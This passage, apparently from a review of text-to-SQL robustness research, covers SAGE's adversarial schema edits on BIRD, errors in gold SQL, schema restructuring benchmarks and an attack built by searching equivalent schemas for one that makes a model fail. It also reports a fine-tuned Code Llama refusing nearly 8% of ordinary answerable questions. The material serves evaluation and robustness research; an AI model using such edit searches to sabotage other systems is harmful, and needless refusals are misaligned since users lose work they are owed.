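SAGE's schema prompts call for changes to the descriptions, value explanations and example values of three to five columns, without renaming any tables or columns. Most of this is rewording, so SAGE is closer to the paraphrase attacks of 2018 than to TextFooler. On Gemma-3, editing only the question exposed failures on 73.75% of the BIRD questions the model had solved. The rate was 51.15% when only the descriptions and examples of the columns needed for the answer were edited, and 48.12% when only those of the other columns were.

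The example values can undermine the test. If the model that writes them invents a value that the database does not contain, a victim model that relies on it will write a filter that matches nothing. The false information would cause that error, rather than poor reading by the victim.

### Many tries and an imperfect referee

A question counts as a failure if any one of SAGE's edits causes an error. With three ideas, three parts of the input and three rounds, SAGE can test a question with up to 21 edits. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 95% of the time, with errors occurring at random. Over 21 independent tries with no edits, it would fail at least once in about 66% of cases. Jia and Liang had the same problem in 2017 when they took the worst of several human answers.

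Chance doesn't explain all the failures. Each question gets only three edits in the first round, so the same 5% error rate would produce a failure on about 14% of questions, but SAGE found failures on 54% for Gemma-3. The first-round figure is therefore much better evidence of a real weakness than the final one. Repeating the unedited questions equally often would show how much of the rest is chance.

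The validity check can also be wrong. On 100 edits, it agreed with the majority of three human annotators 89.3% of the time. The researchers also had GPT-5.1 review 2,000 edits that the check had approved. GPT-5.1 agreed on 96.5% of the edits to questions and 95.6% of those to unneeded columns, but on only 87.4% of those to columns the query needs. So about one in eight approved edits to needed columns may have been invalid.

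Errors like these matter more after a search, because invalid edits are more likely to change the answer. Suppose that 13 of 100 approved edits are invalid, and that valid edits cause an error 20% of the time and invalid ones 60% (both rates are invented). The valid edits then produce about 17 failures and the invalid ones about 8, so nearly a third of the failures come from invalid edits. If the 2,000 edits in the review had all caused errors, the share would be only about an eighth.

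Training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,580 of SAGE's edits gave a small gain, from 4.4% to 9.6% under attack. The model also improved from 42.6% to 52.9% on ordinary BIRD questions, but the comparison was with the untrained model, so training on any BIRD questions might have helped about as much.

### Errors in the reference answers

Any measured drop in accuracy also depends on whether the gold SQL is correct. In *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks are Broken* (January 2026), Jin, Choi and colleagues checked 498 BIRD questions and found errors in 52.8% of them. They also found errors in 66.1% of 121 questions from Spider 2.0-Snow, a benchmark based on business databases. Some gold queries did not match the question, and others misread the data. In one BIRD database, the annotators had marked a column as not useful although it was the only one that separated schools from school districts. Other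 errors came from missing subject knowledge, such as treating "K-12" as grades 1 to 12 and leaving out kindergarten.

The team corrected 100 randomly chosen BIRD questions and reran five leading open-source systems on them. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from fourth place to first, while OpenSearch-SQL fell from 71% to 69% and from first place to third.

A wrong gold query distorts a measured drop in accuracy less than it distorts a ranking of models. If it causes a good answer to be scored as wrong both before and after an edit, the errors cancel. This doesn't hold for ambiguous questions, which made up about 30% of the faulty BIRD questions. One asks for a "doctor's diagnosis" in a database where two tables have a "Diagnosis" column. An edit to a description could lead a model to switch from one reading to the other, and the new answer would count as an error although it is just as defensible.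 ADVETA's rules for added columns are meant to prevent this kind of ambiguity, but in BIRD it was there from the start.

SAGE's choice of questions has a related flaw, because a model can be counted as solving a question when it makes the same mistake as the annotators. Six of OpenSearch-SQL's answers changed from correct to incorrect when only the gold SQL was corrected. In four of those, both its query and the original gold SQL counted without removing duplicates. If an edit to such a question led a model to remove the duplicates, SAGE would record a failure.

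Execution accuracy can also count a wrong query as correct when its results happen to match those of the gold SQL. *SynSQL* (Habibollah and Rafiei, 2026) measured how often this happens by having a language model build a second database for each question. The model sees the question and the schema but not the gold SQL. A query counts as correct only if its results match the gold SQL's on both databases.

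This lowered the scores of every system tested, by 5 to 9 points on BIRD and by 2 to 6 on Spider. On 135 questions from Spider 2.0, GPT-5.4 lost 10 to 14 of its 40 points, depending on which model built the databases. These figures also assume that the gold SQL is right, so some of the lost points may belong to correct queries. On the other hand, some generated databases were too poor to catch wrong queries. For 84 of 500 BIRD questions, the gold SQL found no rows, for instance because the new data had "owner" where the query looked for "OWNER", so a wrong query that also returned nothing would pass.

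An edit can mislead a system without lowering its score, because a wrong query sometimes returns the right result by chance. For example, if an added column leads the system to count the entries in the wrong column, the number is still right when neither column has empty cells.

These errors are too small to explain the main result on Dr.Spider, which uses Spider's databases. VCoT-SQL's three models lost 12.5 to 16.6 points to database edits. Even if lucky matches had raised only the scores before the edits, by the full 6 points, at least half of each loss would remain.

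## 2024 to 2026: splitting, merging and redesigning tables

Dr.Spider's most damaging edits changed how a database stores its facts, for example by splitting a full name into two columns. Database owners make larger changes of this kind when they move columns between tables. The facts stay the same, but the correct query may need different joins. Character, word and sentence attacks cannot make these changes because they rewrite text without changing the links between tables.

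In the student table, renaming "Citizenship" to "Nationality" changes one word of the gold SQL. Suppose the owner instead splits the table in two, so that Student lists each person's country once and Result holds the scores. The query for the names and citizenships of the top three then becomes:

```sql
SELECT Result."Student Name", Student.Citizenship
FROM Result
JOIN Student ON Result."Student Name" = Student."Student Name"
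ORDER BY Result.Score DESC
LIMIT 3
```

### One World Cup, three designs

Fürst, Kosten and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Data Model Robustness of Text-to-SQL Systems*, redesigned a database to make it easier to query. They ran a public service that answered questions about the football World Cup by turning them into SQL, and collected about 6,000 questions around the time of the 2022 tournament. Their database, FootballDB, covers every World Cup since 1930.

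The first design gave each match a home team and an away team, but users seldom mentioned either. They asked things like "What was the score between Germany and Brazil in 2014?", and the query has to allow for either country being the home team. In simplified form, with some invented column names, it looks like this:

```sql
SELECT m.home_goals, m.away_goals
FROM match m
JOIN national_team h ON m.home_team_id = h.team_id
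JOIN national_team a ON m.away_team_id = a.team_id
WHERE m.year = 2014 AND h.teamname = 'Germany' AND a.teamname = 'Brazil'
UNION
SELECT m.away_goals, m.home_goals
FROM match m
JOIN national_team h ON m.home_team_id = h.team_id
JOIN national_team a ON m.away_team_id = a.team_id
WHERE m.year = 2014 AND h.teamname = 'Brazil' AND a.teamname = 'Germany'
```

ValueNet, the text-to-SQL system behind the service, could not write this query because it allowed only one key to link any two tables. The second design therefore moved home and away teams into linking tables of their own. That removed the double link, but queries became longer, and the average number of joins per test question rose from 1.78 to 2.63. The third design stores each match twice, once from each team's side, so the query needs no UNION:

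```sql
SELECT p.goals, p.opponent_goals
FROM plays_match p
JOIN national_team t ON p.team_id = t.team_id
JOIN national_opponent_team o ON p.opponent_team_id = o.team_id
WHERE p.year = 2014 AND t.teamname = 'Germany' AND o.teamname = 'Brazil'
```

This design needed 1.45 joins on average. Fürst and colleagues wrote the correct SQL for 400 user questions under each design. They used 300 of the questions for training and 100 for testing. The table shows execution accuracy with the most training data, or with the best number of example queries in the prompt.

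| System | First design | Second design | Third design |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueNet | 20% | 20% | 25% |
| T5 with PICARD | 29% | 32% | 29% |
| T5 with PICARD, given the keys | 38% | 38% | 41% |
| GPT-3.5 | 41% | 37.5% | 38.5% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 16% | 14.5% | 15% |

Fürst and colleagues conclude that the design matters for small and medium-sized models, while large ones are robust to it. But the test had 100 questions, and moving from the first design to the third gained ValueNet five correct answers and T5 three. Telling T5 which keys link the tables raised its accuracy by 6 to 12 points, more than any redesign did. The test also somewhat favours the third design, because Fürst and colleagues used some of the submitted questions to decide what to change.

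Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs in Database Scenarios*, tested six newer models, including GPT-4o, on the three designs and found that the second gave the worst results. They blame its extra UNIONs and linking tables. The standard deviation of accuracy across the designs was 5.3% of the mean for GPT-4o and between 7.9% and 13.4% for the other models. Larger models may therefore vary less across designs, but the design still affected them.

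### Renaming and restructuring

FootballDB's designs differ in several ways at once, so the results don't show whether systems struggle with an unfamiliar schema or with the new query it requires. Li, Chen and colleagues had tested the two separately in *On the Structural Generalization in Text-to-SQL* (2023). They restructured Spider's databases in four ways: merging two tables, turning a table's name into a value in a column, replacing a linking table with a foreign key, and replacing a foreign key with a linking table. For instance, "singer" might be a table in one database and a value in an "identity" column in another.

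A program rewrote the gold SQL to match the new tables. Unlike a synonym substitution, this kind of edit can be checked automatically, because the old query on the old tables should return the same rows as the new query on the new tables. More than 90% of the edited items passed this check.

The next table gives exact match scores. The middle column covers edits that change the correct query, and the last column covers edits that restructure a part of the database the query doesn't use.

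| Parser | Original Spider | Query has to change | Query stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAT-SQL | 69.8% | 44.7% | 67.7% |
| LGESQL | 70.6% | 45.1% | 67.4% |
| T5 | 59.1% | 25.6% | 57.2% |
| T5 with PICARD | 66.9% | 36.9% | 64.1% |

The parsers handled unfamiliar structure well as long as the old query still worked, but they lost 25 to 33 points when the query had to change. The first result fits the low error rates in MT-Teql, where Ma and Wang had split and merged tables only in ways that should leave the query unchanged.

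Li and colleagues think the parsers had learned to guess the shape of a query from the wording of the question. To test this, they trained a model to predict which SQL keywords, nested queries and calculations the answer would need. It was right for 86.1% of Spider's development questions without seeing the schema and 87.3% when it did. The parsers had also practically memorised their training data. They scored 98% to 99% on it, but 58% to 66% after edits to its databases.

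Renaming and restructuring therefore expose different weaknesses. A parser fails on a renamed column when it doesn't connect the new name to the wording of the question. On a restructured database, it can recognise every name and still write the wrong joins, which a better source of synonyms would not prevent.

### Ten kinds of edit on BIRD

EvoSchema, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, adds, removes, renames, splits and merges both columns and tables in BIRD's databases. GPT-3.5 proposed the new names, while GPT-4 decided how to split or merge tables and rewrote the gold SQL.

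About 30% of GPT-4's splits and merges were of low quality. It took five annotators who knew SQL about 175 hours to check and repair the 2,600 test items, and nobody checked the training items.

A merge can go wrong, as in one published example that combines a table of patients with a table of their laboratory results. The patient's ID becomes the primary key of the new table, so each patient can have only one set of results. The original gold SQL removes duplicate patients, which suggests that a patient could have several.

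Zhang and colleagues score each query partly by its table match F1, which combines precision (the share of the query's tables that are needed) with recall (the share of the needed tables that the query includes). The table shows this score for GPT-4 and for the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama, which they trained both with and without edited schemas. Both models date from 2023 and are long out of date.

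| Test data | Code Llama, ordinary training | Code Llama, trained on edits | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.77 | 90.42 | 88.98 |
| Renamed columns | 85.28 | 85.07 | 83.20 |
| Irrelevant tables added | 57.88 | 89.50 | 85.79 |
| Tables split | 71.99 | 81.55 | 80.68 |
| Tables merged | 85.29 | 87.03 | 86.99 |

The largest drop, to 57.88, occurred because Code Llama was given only the tables that each query needed in ordinary training, so it learned to join every table in its input. The edit adds two irrelevant tables on average. If a query needs two tables and the model joins all four, precision is 50%, recall is 100% and the F1 is 67. If the query needs one table and the model joins three, the F1 is 50. Code Llama's score lies between these values, which is consistent with the model joining nearly every table.

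So this drop says more about the training data than about changes to a schema, since any real database contains tables that a given question doesn't need. Adding irrelevant tables to the training data, without any other edits, raised the score on this test to 88.01. But it lowered the score on split tables from 71.99 to 67.27, so the model needed examples of the other edits too. (The extra databases in an agent's environment are a larger version of the same distraction.)

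GPT-4 lost the most on split tables (8.3 points) and renamed columns (5.8 points). Its execution accuracy hardly changed, however, at 47% on the original databases, 47% on split tables and 45% on renamed columns. The execution figures cover fewer questions, because Zhang and colleagues had to invent values for the edited databases and drop every item whose gold SQL then failed to run. That removed almost half of the split-table items, and the remaining ones may be easier.

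They also had people judge a sample of 200 queries for most kinds of edit. GPT-4 was right on 62% of the original items, 57% with split tables, 57% with renamed columns and 55% with merged tables, each with a margin of error of about seven points. Restructuring therefore probably did GPT-4 some harm, but no more than renaming did. Code Llama with ordinary training fell from 65% to 48% on split tables, and training on edits brought it back to 60%.

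When an edit removes something the query needs, no correct query exists, and the model should decline to answer. Zhang and colleagues trained another copy of Code Llama on such cases as well. It declined about 84% of them but also refused nearly 8% of the ordinary questions.

### More tables or fewer?

Normalization means splitting tables so that the database stores each fact only once. If student A's citizenship changes, two rows need correcting in the original student table, but only one after the split. *Exploring Database Normalization Effects on SQL Generation* (Kohita, 2025) tested eight GPT, Gemini and Claude models on the same data spread over different numbers of tables.

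Every model answered every lookup question correctly on artificial data in a single table, but their accuracy was only 21% to 26% when the same data was in three linked tables. Most of the errors involved the type of join. An ordinary JOIN returns only rows that have a match in the other table, whereas a LEFT JOIN keeps every row of the first table and leaves blanks where there is no match. The models usually dropped the unmatched rows, which the gold SQL usually kept.

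The questions didn't say what to do with unmatched rows, so much of this loss may come from a convention the models couldn't have known. Five example queries in the prompt raised accuracy to between 59% and 94%. Without examples, GPT-4.1 scored 100% with one table, 77% with two and 68% with three on more realistic databases of flights, library loans and classes, where few values were missing.

Kohita found the opposite on real data, arranging a collection of academic papers in three ways and asking lookup questions and questions that required counting or other calculation. GPT-4.1 scored 61% on the design with the most repetition and 79% on each of the two more normalized ones. Claude 3.7 scored 55% on the most repetitive design, and 81% and 79% on the other two.

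Repeated rows caused most of the errors. If a table lists a paper on three rows, a query that counts rows counts the paper three times, and the models often failed to remove duplicates. Scores for the repetitive design were 30 points lower on average for counting and calculation, and 13 points lower for lookups. Whether a split or a merge makes a database harder to query therefore depends on the questions people ask, because splitting can lead queries to lose rows and merging can lead them to count rows more than once.

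### Ten schemas from one description

*Same Data, Different Schemas* (Kanchinadam, Menachery and Deshpande, 2026) starts from an entity-relationship model, which describes the things a database covers, their attributes and how they relate, before anyone decides on tables. In the paper's social media example, a streamer is a kind of creator, a creator is a kind of account, clips come from live streams, and tags can have several aliases.

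A designer can turn such a description into tables in many ways. All accounts can go in one table with a type column, each type can have its own table linked by ID, or streamers and subscribers can have separate, complete tables that repeat the shared columns. A tag's aliases can be stored as a list in one cell or in their own table. The link between a clip and its live stream can be a column in the clip table or a separate table of pairs.

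Kanchinadam and colleagues combined these choices into ten schemas and loaded the same generated data into each. They gave each model one schema at a time, along with 15 questions, and asked for SQL that returned the IDs of the matching records and as little else as possible. They then sorted the returned rows and compared the results for each pair of schemas. With 45 pairs and 15 questions, each model had 675 comparisons. They repeated the experiment with a retail database and 15 new questions. The table shows the share of comparisons in which the results agreed.

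| Model family | Social media | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 81.6% | 88.7% |
| Claude | 67.8% | 82.2% |
| GPT | 43.6% | 69.3% |
| DeepSeek | 33.9% | 47.4% |

The models included Gemini 3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5, all since superseded. The retail questions were less ambiguous, and some of the models tested on them were newer, including GPT-5.4. Either difference could explain the higher agreement on those questions.

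One question was "How many clips were derived from each live stream?" Under a schema that keeps the pairs of clips and streams in a separate table, Claude counted the rows for each stream in that table, which left out streams without clips because they have no rows there. Under another schema, Claude started from the table of live streams and attached the clips with a LEFT JOIN, which keeps such streams and gives them a count of zero. The word "each" favours the second answer, but a user who saw only the first would have no reason to suspect that any streams were missing.

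Other errors were easier to spot. One schema stored live streams in the same table as other live content, which has no host. Asked which streamers had hosted the most live streams, Gemini wrote a query that didn't filter out the other content, so its top result was a blank ID with 2,000 streams.

Models agreed most on questions that needed a simple count over one relationship, and less on questions that combined several relationships, such as live streams and clips for each channel. They also agreed more when the schema kept each kind of thing in its own table than when it mixed several kinds in one.

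For the retail database, Kanchinadam and colleagues also added the entity-relationship model to the prompt, with a description of how the designer had turned it into tables. Disagreement fell from an average of about 28% across the four models to roughly 10%. Much of the difficulty had therefore been working out what the tables represented. Few database owners have such a description available.

The agreement scores are hard to interpret because there were no reference answers. A model that makes the same mistake on all ten schemas gets a perfect score. If a model is right on nine schemas and wrong on one, only 36 of the 45 pairs of answers match, or 80%, so Gemini's 81.6% could correspond to an accuracy of about 90%. With only 15 questions, each one accounts for nearly seven percentage points.

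The experiment also did not measure how often a model's answers disagree when the schema stays the same. Kanchinadam and colleagues report that DeepSeek wrote a correct query for one schema and an incorrect query for another, even though the relevant tables had the same structure in both. The schema can't be responsible for that difference, so some of the other disagreements are probably due to chance too. But results that match by luck on a single set of data may hide some inconsistency.

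### Redesigning tables to help the model

If the arrangement of tables affects accuracy, database owners can use that to improve it. *The Case for Text-to-SQL Friendly Logical Database Design* proposes leaving the original tables unchanged and giving the model clearer names, a smaller selection of tables, and views. A view is a stored query that behaves like a table, so if a view already joins three tables, the model doesn't have to write those joins.

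The test combined BIRD's 11 development databases into one schema of 75 tables. GPT-5.4 mini scored 52.8% without changes, 55.5% with views and 52.9% with clearer names. The paper suggests that stronger models already understand unclear names but still benefit from ready-made joins. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a weaker model, gained nothing from views alone but rose from 48.1% to 52.3% with all three changes.

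A single view that joined all the tables would do more harm than good. One question is how many connections a particular atom has, and the correct answer is 498. When the query also joins the bond and molecule tables, which it doesn't need, the count falls to 377 because the joins drop connections whose bond is missing from the data.

Even the carefully chosen changes broke some queries. With all three applied, Gemini corrected 74 of its earlier errors but got 42 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly. Accuracy on a database of card games fell by 5.4 points. Most of the new errors arose because the system had hidden a table the query needed or offered an unsuitable view.

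### Are these edits adversarial?

Nobody chose these edits to fool a model. Fürst and colleagues wanted to help their model, Zhang and colleagues applied edits largely at random, and Kanchinadam and colleagues chose their ten schemas in advance. The edits could still produce adversarial examples, because the definition depends on an edit's effect, not the editor's intention. A schema that leads Claude to leave out streams without clips would qualify, as long as people who know SQL would write the right query for it.

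None of these studies measured how often people would make errors on the same databases. Some of the difficulty is probably not specific to models, since Kohita cites experiments from 2001 and 2002 in which people also made more errors when querying more normalized databases. One condition for a valid schema edit is that people can still query the database correctly, and a complicated design may fail that condition even if it keeps every fact.

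Restructuring would need a search to become an attack, and the ten equivalent schemas already provide the candidates. An attacker could try each question on all ten and keep a schema on which the model fails. Some of those failures would happen by chance, as some of SAGE's on BIRD probably did.

Kanchinadam and colleagues propose the reverse use, in which a system would put the same question to several equivalent versions of a database and warn the user when the results differ. This would catch the missing streams as long as at least one version led to the right query, but would miss any mistake the model makes on every version.
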